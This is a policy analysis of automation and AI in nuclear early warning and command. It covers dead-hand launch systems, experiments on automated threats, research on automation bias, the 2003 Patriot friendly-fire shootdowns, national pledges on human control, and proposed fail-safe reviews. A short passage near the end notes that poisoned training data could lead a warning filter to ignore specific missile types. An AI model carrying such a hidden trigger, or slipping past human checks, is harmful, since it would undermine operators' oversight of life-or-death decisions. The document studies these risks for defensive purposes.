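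Yarynich believed that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and the leader died. This is a stronger argument about time pressure than the one for faster analysis, because Perimeter removes the need to decide before the warheads arrive.

Perimeter introduces a new kind of error, because a broken link does not prove that anyone is dead. As the failure of the AT&T switch showed, officers can mistake lost contact for an attack. In a conventional war, bombing could cut communications with Moscow while Perimeter was on, leaving the explosion sensors and the officer in the bunker as the remaining safeguards. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have nevertheless argued that the United States needs its own dead hand, partly because new weapons leave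 less time to respond.

### Automated launch as a threat

A state might also automate launch to frighten an opponent into backing down. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed country convincingly, because carrying out the threat invites retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, and a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer makes a similar commitment, at least if the opponent believes the leader has done so.

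*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this in three experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other AI would launch automatically if Russia's early warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

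The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the threat under Putin's control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Support for NATO action despite the threat | Lower | Lower (not significant) | About 9 points lower |
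| Expected chance of accidental use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher (not significant) |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9 percent of the others. The researchers then removed a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. With this milder wording, the difference in support for NATO action was no longer statistically significant among the public. The politicians also read the milder wording, but each judged both threats, which makes small differences easier to detect in a small group.

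The politicians thought Russia was about equally likely to carry out either threat, at 38.5 percent for Putin's and 39.1 percent for the automated one, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The nine-point difference amounts to about ten of the 117 politicians, so the result needs repeating with a larger group.

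In August 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz took the argument to a wider audience in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. They point out that Perimeter was defensive, because it was meant to guarantee retaliation, and argue that a state could use automation offensively to protect a conquest. They say their experiments showed that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down, but the politicians did not find the automated threat significantly more credible, and the second public sample was not significantly more willing to back down. The researchers do not recommend such systems, but they want governments to prepare for adversaries that might adopt them. Russia has not matched the public commitments to human control that other nuclear powers have made.

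A real government would also have to convince its opponent that the system was on. Intelligence agencies had confirmed this for the participants, but outsiders have argued for more than 30 years about what Perimeter does. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a partly believed claim could raise the perceived risk.

Threatening to launch automatically would also endanger the state making the threat, because early warning data would trigger the launch. In 1979 and early 1980, American officers held a conference on a possible threat about once every four days. If Russian sensors produced doubtful alerts at that rate, an automated system left on for a two-week crisis would have to correctly reject about four of them, with no officer to telephone the radar site.

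## Whether human operators catch the software's errors

A person can reject the software's output at almost every step of the American warning process. Psychologists have studied whether people in that position do so since the 1990s, mostly with simulated flight tasks.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output when other evidence contradicts it, such as accepting a false missile track that the radar data don't support. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the software did not report it, such as missing a real launch that a filter removed from the screen. Omission errors are harder to guard against through a long shift because the officer has to keep looking when the display shows nothing unusual, rather than check a report that is already there.

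People can also trust a machine too little. Operators who have seen many false alarms may start to ignore the system, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. The Space Force has reported about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. At that rate, an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.9 percent of the time, so the effect is partly a reasonable response to weak evidence. It becomes dangerous when operators dismiss a real attack out of the same habit.

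Algorithm aversion is a general reluctance to take a machine's advice, even when the machine has the better record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

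Operators can accept a false warning or reject a real one, and reducing one error can increase the other. An officer who learns to doubt every warning will catch more false warnings but will be slower to accept a real one.

### A monitoring task with and without an aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. According to the abstract, the people without the computer did better. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives fuller figures that favour the computer in some respects.

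In Skitka's experiment, 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button when they passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, the aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. Skitka told the students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

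| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, users gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events and about 6 fewer on the other 12. That is a net gain if all the events matter equally, but the 12 matter more in a warning centre, because a main reason for employing the officers is to catch the rare cases in which the software is wrong.

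On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that 82 percent of its instructions were correct when 94 percent were. They still followed about two thirds of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map tended to make more errors.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. In an experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs that shared responsibility for monitoring. The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. Adding people to a conference call may therefore achieve little if they all rely on the same display. In June 1980, the other command posts helped expose the false alarm because their screens showed different numbers.

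### The lumberjack effect

Skitka compared having an aid with having none, but designers usually have to decide how much of a task to automate. Under the "lumberjack effect", more automation improves results while the machine works but worsens them when it fails, just as a taller tree has farther to fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base the idea on a meta-analysis, or combined analysis, of earlier studies.

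The meta-analysis covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It defined degree using Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, which run from acquiring information to acting on a decision. The degree was higher if the machine did more within a stage or took over a later one. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means performance always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

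The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after the automation had broken down and people had to do the task themselves. The gap was wider (+0.68 and −0.90) in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to selecting an action. Only six experiments made that change, and not all of them measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 depends on very few results. A likely explanation is that people who still choose the action have to keep track of what is happening.

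This would favour software that combines sensor tracks over software that recommends a response. But the rankings ignore the size of a difference, so a small drop counts as much as a large one. The breakdowns were also unlike the most dangerous failures in early warning. In the experiments, the automation stopped and people took over, whereas a warning system that mistakes sunlight for missiles keeps running and displays a believable attack. That failure is closer to the wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment.

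Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis's selection of studies was reasonable, but doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex system. Wickens and colleagues reply that their critics, who found no lumberjack effect, had not tested for it properly. The critics' caution applies to nuclear warning, where NORAD's 84 computers behaved in ways that surprised their operators. But it doesn't support more automation, because we can't assume that operators will recover well if nobody can predict how a complex system will fail.

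### Advice to cadets and civilians

The most relevant recent evidence comes from an experiment that researchers ran with the general public in 2022 and with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the results for 9,000 adults in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues compare 236 cadets with 702 of those adults who were similar in age and education.

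Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They then usually received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

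Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. They measured each participant's background in AI, which included knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it. In their statistical model, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background. It rose to 25 percent for those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. This pattern fits their expectation, but the differences are modest. The model also counts changes of answer after both right and wrong advice, so the people with the most background may have rejected some good advice along with the bad.

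The task was also very hard for the public. On average, participants correctly identified 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice that might be right, so some of the apparent automation bias may have been sensible.

To study mistakes more directly, Kahn and colleagues selected rounds in which the AI was wrong and the participant could see enough of the aircraft to know it. They estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference.

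However, these results don't show that training was the cause. The cadets were much better at the task from the start, identifying 77 percent of practice aircraft correctly, against 52 percent for the comparison group. The analysis adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took part three years later, after AI tools had become more common.

Kahn and colleagues found no such advantage in accepting good advice. They report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of all rounds with AI advice in the easier half. Because only about half of the advice was correct, that would mean rejecting roughly nine correct recommendations in ten. The figure is weak evidence about algorithm aversion because it probably includes many people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to change it.

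Nor did the experiment test omission errors, since the adviser never stayed silent while an enemy aircraft went past.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which fire interceptors at aircraft and missiles, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

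A Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado on 22 March as it was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal and would have threatened the battery. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the British investigation suspected a power failure that the crew could not see from their instruments.

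The American investigation concluded that the battery's crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British report also named Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors. These findings suggest that the crew did what the Army had taught them, but that the Army had not prepared them to recognise this kind of mistake.

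Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave officers time for a second look.

Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and the interceptor destroyed the F/A-18. The human check that the commanders had added failed because readying a launcher in automatic mode also allowed it to fire.

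An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged with hindsight. He argues that in both shootdowns the crews did what their training and commanders had encouraged. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, supports much of his argument. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such a design would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

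The two friendly aircraft lost in 41,000 flights amount to about one in 20,000, but they made up 18 percent of the 11 missiles and aircraft in these engagements. As with false missile warnings, real threats were so rare that even a low error rate made a large share of the alarms false. Crews who had learned that the software was nearly always right could easily have trusted it just as much on the few tracks it marked as targets.

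The Board did not say in its unclassified report how long the crews had to decide. Michael Vane, the general whose request led to Hawley's review, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley adds that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and quick for people to take part in directly.

The software's history made the problem worse. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Safeguard's computers were designed to control the defence against the opening attack of a nuclear war, at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft are common and identifying objects is harder. Hawley believes the Army became complacent after Patriot appeared to work against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and trusted the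 automatic mode too much.

The crews had also lost skills. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports from an Army briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied". Narrow training was at least partly to blame, not just automation, but officers at a warning centre could also lose the ability to interpret raw infrared data if software always did it for them.

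The comparison with nuclear warning is limited because a Patriot crew could destroy an aircraft with one wrong decision, while a warning officer who accepts a false alarm passes it to other people who can still reject it. However, those people depend on the officer's report and may have no better evidence.

### Would Petrov have doubted a more reliable system?

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* warns that people could surrender their judgement to an automated system in a crisis. Petrov may have rejected the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because he did not fully trust the new satellites, and a system with a long record of success might have convinced him that the alarm was real.

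Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Patriot's reputation after 1991 seems to have similarly encouraged automation bias.

Distrust alone is weak protection against software errors. Skitka's students underestimated how reliable their automated aid was, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions. (Her text and her table disagree on whether those who trusted it more made more errors.) Petrov also had a reason to doubt the warning that did not depend on the satellites' record, since five missiles did not fit the attack he expected. In November 1979, NORAD's officers could check the sensors directly. Both advantages would have remained even if the computers had been more reliable.

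A more reliable system also produces fewer false alarms. Suppose an unreliable system produces one convincing false alarm a year and officers believe 5 percent of them, or one every 20 years on average. If a better system produces one every ten years and officers believe 30 percent, they would believe one about every 33 years. In this example, the better system would be more dangerous only if officers believed more than half of its false alarms.

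The argument about Petrov is therefore plausible for a single alarm, but it is not a good reason to prefer unreliable software. It better supports not treating a long record as evidence about unfamiliar conditions, such as sunlight at an untested angle. In such conditions, an officer would still have a strong reason to believe the software, even though its record no longer applied.

### Showing the evidence and the uncertainty

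Designers could show officers the original sensor data next to the software's conclusion, since direct sensor readings helped officers reject the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980. According to slides from NASA, making an automated system's workings visible can reduce the harm when it fails without giving up its benefits.

Skitka's results show that a display may not be enough. Her students had accurate gauges and knew they were accurate, but still followed instructions that contradicted the gauges. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no significant difference. Other experiments suggest that people may not check the other evidence fully, may check it and discount it, or may look straight at it without taking it in. The lumberjack meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it covered too few experiments to rule one out.

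A display of uncertainty could help officers decide which warnings to check. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment responded to such information, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to how often members of the public changed theirs.

Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good judgement, and outside the experiment it probably would be. In the experiment, the label did not predict whether the advice was right, because the researchers had assigned the two independently, and the cadets could not have known that. A confidence rating on a warning screen could mislead officers in the same way if engineers had based it on tests that did not resemble the current situation.

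The evidence therefore favours showing officers raw data, as long as they have the time and skill to use it. The evidence for showing a single confidence score is weaker. According to Kahn and colleagues, overly simple or mentally demanding explanations can also increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

### Training with failures

Skitka also compared three kinds of training. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and told a second group that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the third group followed 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant, but requiring people to check had no clear effect by itself.

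None of the training reduced omission errors, in which people fail to notice what the machine left out. Teaching people about automation bias did help them question what the machine reported, but even the best group followed more than two fifths of the wrong instructions.

These students heard about failures but did not practise with them. Instructors could add false warnings to drills and leave out some reports. Other experiments suggest that seeing an aid fail affects people more than seeing a run of correct results, which supports this kind of practice. But none of the 18 lumberjack experiments used it, so they provide no evidence about how well it works.

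The mix of real and false attacks in training would affect how officers respond to warnings. They might learn to dismiss real attacks if most simulated ones turned out to be software errors, or to trust every warning if almost all were real, as in a traditional war exercise. Drills should therefore include real and false attacks that look equally convincing at first, so that officers have to check the evidence to tell them apart. NORAD would also need to keep the drills off its live system, where simulated attack data caused a false alarm in 1979.

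*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, summarises the two main recommendations that Hawley's laboratory made after the shootdowns. The Army should redesign the automation to give operators more effective control, and it should reconsider how much expertise they need. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator involvement, with changes to software, displays and training. These recommendations follow from a careful study of what went wrong, but they are not evidence that a retrained crew would have spared either aircraft. The F/A-18 was shot down despite the standby rule, which also gave people more control.

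Holding people accountable for mistakes has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But these pilots may already have been more careful, so the result doesn't show that a commander could produce the same effect with an order.

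### Asking for a human estimate first

An officer who sees "five missiles, high confidence" before looking at the data may interpret the data in light of that conclusion. To prevent this, the software could withhold its conclusion until the officer has examined the sensor data and recorded a judgement. Any disagreement between the officer and the software would then be visible, and the officer would have to explain a change of mind.

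The aircraft experiments offer some evidence on whether an independent first judgement prevents automation bias, because every participant answered before receiving advice. Wrong AI advice still changed the answers of about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the public in the rounds that Kahn and colleagues examined, so a first judgement doesn't eliminate the bias. The experiments don't measure how much it helps, because no group saw the advice first.

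Lack of time is the main obstacle to catching software errors in a warning centre. In Blair's timeline, NORAD issues its confidence report only about three minutes after a missile is first detected. Operators also could not examine each of the more than 200 potential missile events a day from scratch. It would be more practical to do so only for possible threats to North America, which led to about 98 conferences a year in 1979 and early 1980.

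A second officer could make an independent estimate from the sensor data alone while the first works with the software, so that neither has to wait. In Skitka's study, pairs did no better than individuals at catching the software's errors, but both members of each pair saw the same aid. An officer who saw only the sensor data could not copy the software's mistake, although the officer and the software could still both be wrong if the sensor was at fault.

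Independently assessing a reported missile does not help operators catch omission errors. To find those, operators would have to classify a random sample of the signals the software discarded, without seeing its rating. This would also give them regular practice reading raw data. The idea is reasonable, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

### From the laboratory to the warning centre

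Most of the people in these experiments were students or members of the public who had learned the task minutes earlier. Warning officers have far more training, and the cadets' results suggest that the extra training may help. But three of the 18 lumberjack experiments used experts such as pilots, and the researchers found no sign that expertise changed the overall pattern.

The frequency of errors also differs greatly. Skitka's aid was wrong 12 times in little more than an hour, while an officer might never see a convincing false attack in a career. Long periods without a serious error could make officers less watchful than the students. But officers know that a nuclear attack is extremely unlikely and that a mistake could be catastrophic, so they may examine a warning much more critically than the students, who had little reason to find a red gauge surprising.

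The best evidence about real warning crews is still their own record. American officers rejected false attacks on their screens on four days in 1979 and 1980. If these were four independent tests, the results would be compatible with officers accepting up to 53 percent of such false attacks, at the 95 percent confidence level. The record is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be, because one of the false attacks lasted only six seconds and the three in 1980 had the same cause and displayed implausible numbers.

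The record contains even less evidence on whether officers would believe a real attack. Researchers could measure both errors by putting experienced warning crews in a realistic simulator and mixing false attacks, real ones and silent software failures without telling them which was which. None of the experiments described here did this.

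## Rules, reviews and tests for deciding what software may do

Of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all but Russia have publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France and China. Some of these promises cover only the decision to launch, while others also cover the information that leads to it. The difference matters for warning software because it does most of its work before any leader has a decision to make.

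### The wording of the pledges

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to "maintain a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, quotes the full sentence. Britain and France adopted versions of this promise later the same year. The UN General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes their policy as "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

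On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed that they would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording does not cover the work of informing that decision, so a government could let software classify every heat signal, combine all the sensor data and rank the launch options, and still keep the promise as long as a person gave the order.

The broader wording also has gaps. None of the quoted statements defines "critical", so officials could argue that hiding one doubtful track out of 200 a day is not critical to informing a president. A person can also be in the loop without understanding what the software has done. For example, an officer who must press a button to send a fused score of 0.97 to the next command post is in the loop, even without access to the data behind the score.

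| Statement | What people must control | Filter that hides tracks it rates as false | Software that ranks launch options |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Unclear; depends on the meaning of "critical" | Allowed if a person acts on the ranking |
| Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions | Unclear, for the same reason | Allowed if people stay in control and involved |
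| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Allowed | Allowed if a person decides |

The history of the American promise suggests that its supporters were thinking mainly about the launch decision. Chris McGuire, one of the officials ChinaTalk interviewed, proposed such a promise at the White House in mid-2021. That same year, a national commission on AI recommended limits on its use in nuclear employment decisions. McGuire recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let AI make such a decision. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to help early warning greatly, so he does not read the promise as a barrier to warning software.

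Pranay Vaddi, the other official, would not call the 2024 statement an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. Anything firmer would require each to know how the other's military uses AI, which both keep secret.

### What American commanders say

Senior American officers have repeated the promise in looser terms. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* covers a 2025 conference at which Air Force and Space Force officers discussed AI in NC3. They insisted that a machine alone would never decide to use nuclear weapons, but said people had to be in the loop or at least on it. A person on the loop supervises a system and can stop it, but the system does not wait for approval. The Patriot crews of 2003 had this role in automatic mode, and one battery fired before anybody intended it to.

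STRATCOM's stated policy is to adopt AI while keeping human judgement. General Cotton called for AI in NC3 even before his 2025 testimony to Congress (Breaking Defense, 2024). GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that his successor, Correll, wants AI integrated in a way that "preserves human judgment" and reduces the risk of miscalculation. Correll also believes that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning and command will have a "possibly existential advantage". These aims can conflict, because a commander who expects such an advantage has a strong reason to shorten slow tests. In their reported remarks, neither commander specifies which warning subtasks a person must perform.

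There may be less pressure to hurry for now than such statements imply. Researchers Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some uses, such as cybersecurity for NC3, but the department was focusing on intelligence analysis, planning, conventional operations and office work.

### The vote at the United Nations

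On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, whether or not they contain AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

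No nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 analysis from a research school in Singapore, summarises how they voted and why:

- **United States, Britain and France:** voted against, because the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3.
- **Russia:** voted against, because it considered a debate in the General Assembly premature before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed the matter among themselves.
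- **China:** abstained, for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states.
- **Pakistan:** abstained, because the text left out risks beyond NC3 and ignored differences in how states manage and disclose their systems.
- **Israel and North Korea:** voted against.
- **India:** abstained.

The resolution approvingly quotes American, British and French promises to maintain human control, so those governments' votes against it do not show that they have abandoned human control. Their objection is accurate, since the only benefits of AI that the resolution names are for nuclear disarmament, such as better verification. But the demand for "oversight" of whole NC3 systems is broader than the US–Chinese statement and would cover a filter in a warning centre. A government that wanted freedom to automate such tasks would have had a reason to vote no even if the text had praised AI.

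American policy on military AI in general has changed more clearly. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States supported a broad resolution on the subject in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025. The U.S. delegation explained its opposition to the broad 2025 resolution by warning of a "global governance regime" that would put a critical technology under central control. The full Assembly passed that resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

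The definition of AI could weaken even a sincere policy. RSIS uses the term in this context only for systems trained on large datasets, while the Federation of American Scientists also counts software with programmed rules. A state that adopted the narrower definition could publish a strict AI policy that does not cover its rule-based fusion software.

Russia's silence leaves other governments to guess whether it has automated a launch decision, though the silence is not evidence that it has. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop feared that states would assume the worst, including that a rival had connected automatic launch to early warning. A published Russian policy could reduce that fear somewhat, although outsiders could not inspect the software.

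The resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda again for 2026. RSIS values the resolution mainly as a start to regular discussion. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) is more sceptical, citing rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

### The missing American guidance

Participants in the Federation's workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to NC3. They also knew of no way to compare such a proposal with a change in doctrine or ordinary technology that might achieve the same result at less risk.

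Later statements from outside government are also reasonable evidence that no adequate public standard existed, though they cannot rule out classified guidance. In December 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* still described a "clear and urgent need" for frameworks and guidelines. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued that the frameworks for managing the risks were still missing. Both organisations run projects to fill this gap, so they have an interest in pointing it out.

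The missing comparison with other remedies may matter as much as the missing metrics. Reviewers who assessed only whether a machine-learned classifier works would never consider simpler remedies, such as adding a second satellite with a different viewing angle or ending launch under attack.

### How a fail-safe review works

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of nuclear weapons and the systems around them, intended to minimise the risk of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that take AI into account.

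The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* provides questions that governments could use. It pairs each recommended safeguard with questions about how a state applies it, and it explicitly includes tactical warning and attack assessment systems. For a new piece of warning software, a review based on it would go roughly as follows:

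1. Reviewers establish what the software does and which measures of accuracy and reliability it has to meet.
2. They check that the military uses it only for tasks on which it has been thoroughly tested.
3. Specialists attack it, for example by breaking into the network or feeding it altered data.
4. Staff switch it off to find out whether a parallel system, a manual procedure and backup communications can replace it.
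5. Reviewers study how operators use it and look for measurable signs of overreliance.
6. They record their findings, and the next review checks whether anyone acted on them.

The fifth step requires reviewers to add known errors to the software's output in a simulator and count how many the operators reject. This is the only way to tell whether operators who accept the output 99 percent of the time are relying on it too much or the software is right that often.

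The framework's main weakness is that its questions are open-ended and have no pass mark. One question is how a state validates performance during testing. A military that had tested a filter on 83 real launches could answer as fully as one that had used 3,000, although the smaller test could not rule out a miss rate of 3 percent. States also assess themselves. The independent reviewers that the Nuclear Threat Initiative insists on would help, but the organisation notes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Few people could review both, and fewer would have the necessary security clearance.

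Machine learning software can also change after reviewers approve it. Isabelle Williams points out in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's article that earlier reviews could assume that a system behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately. The Defense Innovation Unit has asked for software that continuously updates its models of foreign weapons. If reviewers approve it in January and it updates every week, by June the warning centre is using a version they have never examined. The military would have to freeze the approved version or repeat the important tests after every update.

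Reviewers could miss AI that is used outside NC3 but affects how leaders interpret a warning. Williams lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations and the wider information environment among the places where AI could have this effect. For example, a review limited to the warning centre's own computers would not examine a language model that had summarised the morning's intelligence for the centre's officers.

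### Four questions about one subtask

These sources contain the material for a shorter test that a military could apply to each subtask before delegating it. The Federation's workshop considered AI most useful where there were clear metrics, real data and human oversight. Participants were less worried about outputs that people could check without time pressure. The European Leadership Network adds parallel systems and manual fallbacks. Launch under attack adds the problem of an order that nobody can cancel. Together they suggest four questions:

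1. Can engineers check the software's outputs against real data?
2. Can a person verify an output in the time available?
3. Does an independent channel remain if the software is wrong?
4. Can people reverse the action that follows?

Whether an action can be reversed should determine how strong the other answers need to be. If it is easy to reverse, people can correct a mistake afterwards, so weaker answers may be acceptable. If it is irreversible, the first three answers all need to be yes, because each covers a different failure. Good test data do not help with an unfamiliar signal, a careful officer cannot check what the display omits, and a second sensor is useless if nobody has time to consult it.

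The test applies to a specific use of the software, so the same program can pass for labeling a track and fail for deleting one.

### A filter for false infrared tracks

The Space Force has plenty of false tracks for testing a filter but, at the rates it reports, only about 65 real events a year, and no data exist for a large attack. Even if a filter missed none of the real events in its first year, its true miss rate could still be as high as 4.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

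An operator can still look at a track that the filter labels as doubtful, but people can check a hidden track only afterwards. A filter that hid 80 percent of false tracks would hide about 170 a day, which one person could check in less than three hours at a minute each.

Checking every hidden track reveals lost launches much sooner than checking a small sample. Suppose the filter loses one real launch in 20. A reviewer who checked every hidden track and recognised each launch would find a lost one about every four months. If the same reviewer checked a random 5 percent of hidden tracks, finding one would take about six years on average.

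If a software filter hides a satellite's infrared track of an intercontinental missile, radar may still detect the missile independently, though about 12 minutes later than the satellite would. Officers who looked for satellite confirmation of the radar report would find none, and could take that as evidence that the radar was wrong. To prevent this, the software could automatically restore any hidden infrared tracks near the missile's calculated path when radar detects a new object.

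Hiding a track is only partly reversible. An operator can restore the track, but the delay matters because NORAD has only about three minutes to assess a detection.

Scattered errors would probably not hide a large attack. If a filter independently missed 3.5 percent of missiles, about 96 or 97 out of 100 would still appear. But a shared cause, such as a new type of motor that the filter did not recognise, could hide nearly all of them. An adversary might also create such a cause deliberately, since RSIS warns that poisoned training data could make a system ignore specific threats. A filter trained on altered records could perform normally until it encountered the type of missile it had been trained to ignore.

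A filter that labels and sorts tracks therefore passes, as long as the operator can still get to the original data. A filter that hides tracks should first run alongside the old system while people review everything it would have removed. After that, the display could still show hidden tracks whenever many appeared at once, though this would cause some extra false alarms.

### Software that ranks responses

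Engineers can check some of the inputs to a ranking of launch options, such as how many missiles are ready and how long they take to arrive, but not the ranking itself. There is no record of nuclear wars to show which response worked best, and no test can show that the formula gives deaths the right weight, because that weight is a moral and political choice.

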